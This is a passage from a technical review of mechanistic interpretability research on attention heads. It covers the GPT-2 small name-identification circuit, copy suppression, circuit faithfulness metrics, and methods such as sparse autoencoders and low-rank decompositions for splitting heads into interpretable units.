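| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | -3.16 |

With both kinds of information reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than the name itself. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 for the original position and -1 for the other one, and let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1, 0 or -1 for the three rows. Wang and colleagues approximate the logit difference as

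$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}} .$$

The average error is about 7% of the baseline. The formula is too low in all six cases, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would improve the fit. The two effects are nearly additive, which isn't guaranteed in a network with so many nonlinear steps.

This position seems to be relative. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John", the logit difference was almost unchanged at 3.57.

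### Where the position comes from

On average, the S-inhibition heads give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John", and they don't attend to the first one directly. Yet what they write depends on the first one's position. Other heads must have brought that information to the second "John", so this is V-composition. Patching paths to the S-inhibition heads' values identified two pairs of heads.

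One pair of heads attends from the second "John" to the first. The other pair are induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and would usually predict "went" here. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the output of these heads as a pointer to a position. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by patching both pairs from sentences in which only the position differed. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

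Together with some weaker heads of the same kinds, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
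| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

Some of these labels rest on less evidence than others. Wang and colleagues didn't check the weights of the duplicate token heads to see whether their QK circuits match identical tokens and their OV circuits copy positions. They also couldn't explain how the induction heads' output becomes a pointer, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

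The account does predict, though, that if the model rules out "John" because he is mentioned twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in them, which the account doesn't cover.

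### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. Taken alone, this result might suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

Repeating the path patching after the knockout showed that heads with little direct effect before now supported the right name. The two negative heads opposed it less, and one of them, 10.7, changed sign and began to support it. This was an early case of self-repair. Wang and colleagues selected eight of the newly important heads, using an admittedly arbitrary cutoff of 2%, and called them backup name movers.

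The eight heads don't have much in common in the intact model. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". They are grouped by what they do after an intervention, so a different knockout might have produced a different group.

### Faithful but incomplete

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every attention head outside it, and also the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no assigned role. The circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $C$ is the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

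All the MLPs stayed active in this test. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore need the MLPs to solve the task, and the 87% measures only how little the other attention heads matter when the MLPs are active.

A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If either of two identical routes is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that route breaks the circuit and not the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also required

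$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. There are far too many sets to check, so they tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The first two methods found only small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what the heads in them had in common.

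A simpler circuit leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the weaker ones, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. By faithfulness alone, it is the better explanation, even though it omits two heads with large effects. However, it failed the completeness tests on random sets and whole classes of heads, which the full circuit passed. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

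Redundancy also limits what we can learn from a list of single-head effects. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proves more generally that measuring components one at a time can't identify interactions between them, however many measurements we make. Capturing these interactions requires at least a separate term for each pair, which adds 325 terms for 26 heads.

### What head 10.7 does on ordinary text

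Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's prediction, which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more specific function by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On this account, the head opposes "Mary" because the name movers have already predicted that name and it occurs earlier in the text. The head has no special connection with names or indirect objects.

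Under this account, the OV circuit should lower the logit of whatever token the head attends to. McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate how attending to each token changes every token's logit, with the output of the first MLP in place of the raw embedding. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten lowered most. On real text where the head attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78.24%, so the weights predict the head's behaviour fairly well.

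The QK circuit should direct attention to tokens that the model is predicting. The stream contains such a prediction as a component along the token's unembedding row, so McDougall and colleagues used that row as the query and the first MLP's output for each token as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the matching key got the highest score. The head seems to respond to predictions in particular, since matches were clearly weaker when the query was also an output of the first MLP. This comparison matters because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head could have simply been matching similar vectors.

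Neither percentage says how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept contributions only from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point. From each of these they kept only the part along the token's own unembedding row, and only if it was negative. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after this change, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the divergence when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by an average, the share explained is

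$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} .$$

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the sources gave 95.2%, and restricting only the direction gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes rather than where it attends. The account also doesn't predict how strongly the head will suppress a token in a given context. It does cover ordinary text, however, whereas the 2022 label covered 15 templates.

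It also explains part of the surprising knockout result. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before head 10.7 acts, so the head has less to suppress. If a negative head's contribution goes from -1.5 to -0.5, the logit difference recovers by 1 although no head has added any new support for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect over all heads downstream of the name movers and attributed 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, so after the knockout they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

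What the backup heads respond to is less clear. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output along the unembedding row of "Mary" from the backup heads' queries, most of those heads hardly changed, even though that part raises the name's logit. They must be reading something in the other directions, which DLA ignores because those directions don't affect the logit.

### The same parts in a larger model

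A circuit in one small model might be an accident of its training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching in GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of heads in the same order. One difference is head 19.1, whose OV circuit lowers the logit of whatever token the head attends to, as in the negative heads of GPT-2 small. But its QK circuit directs attention to the second "John" instead of "Mary", so the head helps the right answer. It had the largest direct effect of any head.

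Merullo and colleagues then studied a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They compared the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of 32, or 78%, were the same. In the colour task, the mover heads copy colours instead of names. A task about plausible end years for an event shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit, so two tasks don't always overlap this much.

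GPT-2 medium gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always answers with one of the three listed colours. Its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

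Setting the attention requires knowing the right answer, so this isn't a usable repair. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, since head 19.1 directly lowers the logits of the colours it attends to. Changing only the inhibition heads is a better test of the circuit. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the movers attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the name task predicts.

The results are less clear in Gemma-3-4B, a newer model. *Test, then Route* (2026) looked for name movers there by swapping the roles of the two people. The strongest head restored only 0.27 of the change in logit difference, and three of the top ten had a copy score of zero. At least by this method, the model appears to spread the task over many weak heads.

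### How firm is the 87%?

The faithfulness score depends on choices that have little to do with the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recomputed it with other reasonable choices and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The 2022 hypothesis specifies connections and positions, so this version should test it best, but its median score was well over 100%. Two changes lowered the score: replacing outputs with those from a single sentence instead of an average, and knocking out heads at every position instead of only at positions outside their assigned ones. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

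The score even depends on whether you average across sentences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 4.5 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3 for the circuit and 3.5 for the model, or 86%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average to about 113%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Using the other order, Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. But scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, so the circuit and the model disagree on many sentences even when the average is good.

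If activations are replaced with zeros, the circuit has to include the components that make the model predict a name. Replacing them with averages over sentences with three names leaves that prediction in place. The choice of ablation is therefore part of the definition of the task, and a score means little unless the ablation is specified. Miller and colleagues don't conclude that one method is right.

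The size of the circuit also depends on the required faithfulness score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) ranked connections with a gradient-based method on the name task. An ordinarily trained model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. An adversarially trained version's circuit looked equally large at 85%, but it needed only 2,000 connections for 95%.

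### The mistakes the circuit doesn't make

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 sentences and found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of them. Mistakes this rare hardly affect an average. To check whether the circuit makes the same mistakes, the researchers compared the model's choices with those of the 2022 circuit and a circuit found automatically.

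| Circuit | Replacement for other components | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit, 26 heads | average | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| 2022 circuit, 26 heads | single sentence | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Automatic, 6,498 connections | average | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Automatic, 6,498 connections | single sentence | 97.8% | 51.4% |

With averages, the 2022 circuit gives the right name in about 85% of the cases where the model gives the wrong one, and it does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The higher figure of 40.6% isn't clearly an improvement, because the circuit also makes more mistakes of its own in that setting, and with only two names to choose from, some will match the model's. Mistakes tend to be close calls, which small changes can easily reverse, but the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared them with equally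 close correct answers.

They then searched for heads missing from the 2022 circuit. They restored 63 of 3,574 candidate head-position combinations and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences. The share of the model's 225 mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Adding a constant in favour of the wrong name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The restored heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

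Much of that information passes through heads already in the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues patched the change in the S-inhibition heads' output into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, they reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered mistakes. The change depends partly on the object in the sentence. When they replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with the content for "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed undid 68 of those corrections. A word such as "bone" can thus affect which name the model picks through heads named only for the subject, though the experiment doesn't show which property of the word matters.

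The name movers' keys also matter. Wang and colleagues had set them aside because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, where the model has little information about the task. Zhang and colleagues found that five heads in the first layer alter the representation of the right name at that early position. Patching only the resulting keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. With these keys, the name movers took less from the right name and the negative heads took more.

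## Is a whole attention head the right unit to analyse?

Head 10.2 of GPT-2 small is known as one of the backup name movers in the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, but that name covers only one of its jobs. It also copies digits, for example when a text goes from "Image 2/8" to "Image 5/8", and helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of shortened links. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and removing 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss in both of these tasks.

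One job can also involve several heads. Suppose two heads attend to "Mary", and one writes (1, 1, 0) while the other writes (1, -1, 0). The first seems to promote both names, and the second seems to promote "Mary" and suppress "John". Together they write (2, 0, 0), which promotes only "Mary". If a layer has more jobs than heads and spreads them over its heads in this way, researchers call it attention superposition. Analysing one head at a time would then reveal only fragments of several jobs.

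### Years, split words and line breaks

The clearest case of one head doing several things comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that an early-layer head helps measure line width by attending from each newline to a previous one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head does across a broad sample of text, which revealed two more behaviours in the same head. Haiku's tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

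Behaviours that look different to a reader might still be a single behaviour of the head if their tokens produce similar queries and keys. To check this, Luger and colleagues selected the token pairs with the largest $\alpha \lVert f \rVert$, the norm of the vector the head writes for each pair. They then used principal component analysis to plot the queries, keys and outputs of these pairs along the few directions in which they vary most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The norm is used only to find pairs where the head writes a lot, and the researchers then examine those pairs to find out what it writes. Selecting pairs by attention weight would probably have filled the plots with attention sinks, but selecting by norm leaves out any behaviour in which the head writes only short vectors.

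Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a hint, because a direction with high variance needn't affect the attention score. They leave a more direct test to future work, which would split the head into three heads with one job each and check that together they reproduce the original. Even a correct label for a head doesn't give the exact rule for when it attends strongly. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cutoff the earlier analysis hadn't suggested.

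A head can have several jobs without superposition. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along one direction when it handles years and another when it handles split words, so later components can tell the two apart from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head works that way or also shares its jobs with other heads.

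### Splitting scores and outputs into features

Token patterns become harder to read in later layers, where the residual stream holds much more than the identity of the token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call these directions features and label each one by the texts on which it is active. If $a_{jn}$ is the strength of feature $n$ at position $j$ and $d_n$ is its direction, then

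$$x_j = \sum_n a_{jn}\, d_n + b + e_j ,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $e_j$ is the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. An attention score is linear in the vector on each side, so it splits into one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_{im}\, a_{jn}\; d_m^T W_{QK}\, d_n + \text{terms with } b \text{ and } e .$$

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. In the small head, the scores of 0.69 for "Mary" and 0 for "John" could arise like this:

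| Query feature at "to" | Key feature | Score for Mary | Score for John |
|---|---|---|---|
| a name comes next | first name | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| John appeared twice | John | 0 | -0.69 |
| Total | | 0.69 | 0 |

The first pair explains why the head attends to names, but not why it prefers Mary. This preference comes from a negative term in John's score. Without this term, the weights on START, Mary and John would be about (0.64, 0.18, 0.18), and the head would add 0.25 to the logit difference instead of 0.37, even with Mary's score unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can compute such inhibiting terms at every position, but so far they have to search for the important ones by hand.

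The head's output splits in a similar way. The amount that feature $n$ at the source adds along an output feature $m$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}\, a_{jn}\; d_m^T W_{OV}\, d_n .$$

With frozen attention patterns, an attribution graph contains only terms of this second kind. Kamath and colleagues use these terms to find the heads that carry a given link in the graph, then use QK attribution to explain why those heads attended where they did.

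For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the relevant heads attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where the chosen heads compute their keys. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The researchers had to change about 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

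Several pairs of features can contribute independently to one attention score. When Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary Sue" after "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features on both sides match each other. The cross terms, which pair a Mary feature with an aunt-or-uncle feature, are weak. A rank-one QK circuit couldn't do this, because it would reduce each side to a single number, and the cross terms couldn't both be weak if both matches were strong.

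In another example, the answer depends on which heads attend to a word. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set when they don't. The first set's output marks the property as plausible, and the second's marks the statement as discordant. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no, so the comparison seems to take place in the QK circuits. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

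### Where induction becomes fuzzy

The same attribution clarifies what a "fuzzy" induction head does. Literal induction heads match the current token to an earlier copy of it, but some heads in Haiku's middle layers match translations, opposites, or relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle". Luger and colleagues examined one that works on poetry. At "gleam", it attends to the newline after "dream". The strongest feature pair in its QK circuit consists of a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a newline after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then works exactly as it does in literal induction, turning "this token is a newline" into "predict a newline". The head is fuzzy only in where it attends, so an analysis of its OV circuit alone would not distinguish it from an ordinary copying head.

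Heads can also seem to have several jobs when they may have only one. One head picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, but rarely deals with such questions on ordinary text. It also helps classify sentiment and follow dialogue, using different features each time. Its principal component plots show one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for features that landed nearby. Features almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream ended up close to it, and these also marked some piece of content as relevant. In the head that handles years, by contrast, a year feature's nearest neighbours were all about years.

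Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, finding and copying the content that the model has marked as relevant. They aren't convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. "Relevant content" could fit almost any example.

### A head that prefers the odd one out

A head in the middle layers attends mostly between places and people, but often between ones that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the cities in that country.

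After subtracting what all countries or all cities have in common, a country's vector in the residual stream has an average cosine of 0.17 with the vectors of its own cities. Once the head's weights have turned the countries into queries and the cities into keys, the cosine is -0.47, while for cities in other countries it is about 0.01. The QK circuit therefore lowers the score of a matching city and barely changes the scores of other cities.

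Ordinary text is much messier. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The strongest pair of features combines Ivory Coast on the query side with Zambia on the key side. This is K-composition, as in an induction head. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the position of "a", so the later head was responding to information that can't be seen from the token alone.

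Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This fits the suppression account, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 means something else about Ivory Coast matters too. Many of the head's other examples don't fit the rule clearly, and some aren't about places. The 98% result shows that the mechanism is real on sentences written to test it, but not how much of the head's behaviour it explains.

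### Four ways to divide attention into smaller units

If heads are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find better ones. They have tried four methods, which differ mainly in how they treat the attention pattern. On the OV side, all four use units that each write along a single direction.

| Method | Attention pattern | What one unit writes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention output | the model's own, left unexplained | one direction |
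| Multi-token transcoder | a fixed mix of the model's frozen patterns | one direction |
| Low-rank sparse attention | a newly learned QK circuit, shared by a group of units | one direction |
| Singular vectors | the head's own QK matrix, split into terms of rank one | one direction, if applied to the OV matrix |

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the weighted averages of values from all heads in a layer, just before the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active on average, depending on the layer. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 76 to 99% of the loss, on a scale where replacing the layer's output with zeros recovers 0%. They inspected 30 random features per layer and found about 80% interpretable. In one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, 90 features were active on average, the reconstruction recovered 75% of the loss, and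 they found 66% of the inspected features interpretable.

To estimate how many heads have several functions, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features most strongly tied to each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they conclude that about 90% of heads do at least two things. This estimate is uncertain because features that look unrelated may serve one general purpose, as the answer-selection head in Haiku shows. They also tied features to heads by the length of each head's part of the feature, measured before the output matrix, so the ranking depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the value vectors.

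The method is more convincing when it leads to a hypothesis that researchers can test without it. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that seem redundant, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues hypothesised from the features of 5.1 that this head copies a token only if at least two matching tokens come before it. They tested this on real examples with such a match by replacing the earlier of the two matching tokens. The average attention of 5.1 to the token to be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

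They also revised part of the account of Mary and John. The signal that steers the later heads away from the first "John" had seemed to give a relative position. Three features in layer 5 suggested instead that it records whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in the first clause. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from prompts that had different names and distances but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to setting the outputs to zero. Using output from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

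An SAE doesn't explain why a head attends where it does, because it starts from what the heads have already moved. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues' *Progress on Attention* describes multi-token transcoders, which include the movement itself. Each feature moves from the source position to the destination through its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns. The mixture can have negative weights, and many features attend to the current token while subtracting the previous one. But the method takes the attention patterns from the model's run, so it describes where information goes without explaining how the model computed those patterns.

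*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attention patterns too. Its method, Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce one attention layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the layer's 12 heads, and only 64 write at any position. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction, but groups of 64 share a full-sized QK circuit. Reusing the original QK matrices left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% for newly learned ones, so the new circuits capture something the original ones don't.

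The resulting units can be very specific. For "36+62=", Llama 3.1 8B brings the first number to the last position through three Lorsa heads. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three. To compare Lorsa with SAEs, He and colleagues had a language model write explanations of the units and use those explanations to predict when the units were active. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six, SAEs scored higher in three, and 15 showed no significant difference. Most units in both methods were never active.

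Luger and colleagues point out that the three trained methods share a problem. If a unit can write only one direction, any job that needs several directions is split across several units. The small head, for example, copies "Mary" along (1, 0, 0) and "John" along (0, 1, 4), so it needs two units, although both follow the same attention pattern and a person would describe them as one job. A real induction head copies thousands of tokens. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction", and Lorsa has one unit for "you" and another for last names.

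There may be no natural number of directions per job, which would make it hard to fix the problem by giving simple jobs one direction and copying jobs many. Jermyn and colleagues looked for such a division by grouping features that travel along similar mixtures of patterns, and found groups of every size, with no gap between small and large ones.

Singular vectors need no training. Any matrix can be written as a sum of terms, each of which reads along one direction, multiplies by a number and writes along another. These directions are the singular vectors. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. If the incoming vectors for the two names have length 1 and are perpendicular, this splits the small head's OV matrix exactly into "copy Mary", with a strength of 2, and "copy John", with a strength of 4.12. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and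 Modi, 2025) reports that such directions reveal independent computations within single heads in tasks that include the one about Mary and John.

Applied to the QK matrix, the same decomposition gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j) ,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the query and key directions of term $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. Nothing in this formula guarantees that the directions mean anything. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy model in which they knew the features and the pairs that the head should respond to. After training, the singular vectors lined up with those features, and the features had become almost perpendicular to one another.

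Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of this alignment in real models: a few terms should account for most of the attention to a token. They first subtracted the average score of the other tokens, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. For heads in Pythia-160M's version of the Mary and John circuit, one to four terms out of 64 were typically enough to reach this relative score. This count can exaggerate how few terms matter, because negative terms lower the total that the largest positive terms have to reach. But by a separate measure, the terms also became more concentrated during training, and this effect disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random. This is good evidence that the directions are special, though the researchers didn't examine the features themselves in the real models.

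Lorsa's results seem to suggest the opposite, since its performance fell sharply when its QK circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues similarly struggled to reproduce attention patterns with pairs of single directions. The two findings are compatible if a head uses only a few dimensions each time it selects where to attend, but uses different ones for different texts.

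### Does one job ever need several heads?

Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition. They trained a version of their transcoder in which each feature could use only one head's attention pattern. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the unrestricted one to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. A second experiment suggested that a single function can also be spread across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the values of two layers needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error.

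He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa unit's output in Pythia-160M. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two and the rest needed three or more. (Their main text puts the share spread over several heads at about 25%, which doesn't match the more detailed count.)

Heads that share a job aren't necessarily in superposition, though. The unit that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, but each is recognisable as an induction head on its own. If several heads do the same thing, any method limited to one of them will reproduce the layer less well, even if each head is easy to understand.

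Luger and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. They suspect that such cases exist, but in May 2026 they wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model, although Jermyn co-wrote both papers. They would also welcome a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads whose strong activity looks unrelated to it. Selecting token pairs by output norm would tend to miss such a feature.

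One day later, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, claimed to have decomposed computations that several heads share. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. They aimed for as few pieces as possible to matter on any input, and for the output to stay almost unchanged when any combination of the others is removed. A piece can extend over all heads in a layer, and most pieces of the query and key matrices had nonzero weights in every head. Braun and colleagues call these weights only indirect evidence of shared computation, since a head can contain part of a piece without contributing much to its function. They therefore also traced three behaviours, including attention to the previous token, through the pieces of one layer.

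This is the strongest claim so far that attention jobs don't follow the boundaries between heads, and it is about a model trained on ordinary text. But it may not meet Luger and colleagues' standard, at least for the previous-token behaviour, which single heads in other models recognisably perform. The decomposition is also approximate. When the researchers removed random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces, the model did about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When they searched for the most harmful removals for 160 steps or more, the removals they found destroyed the model's predictions.
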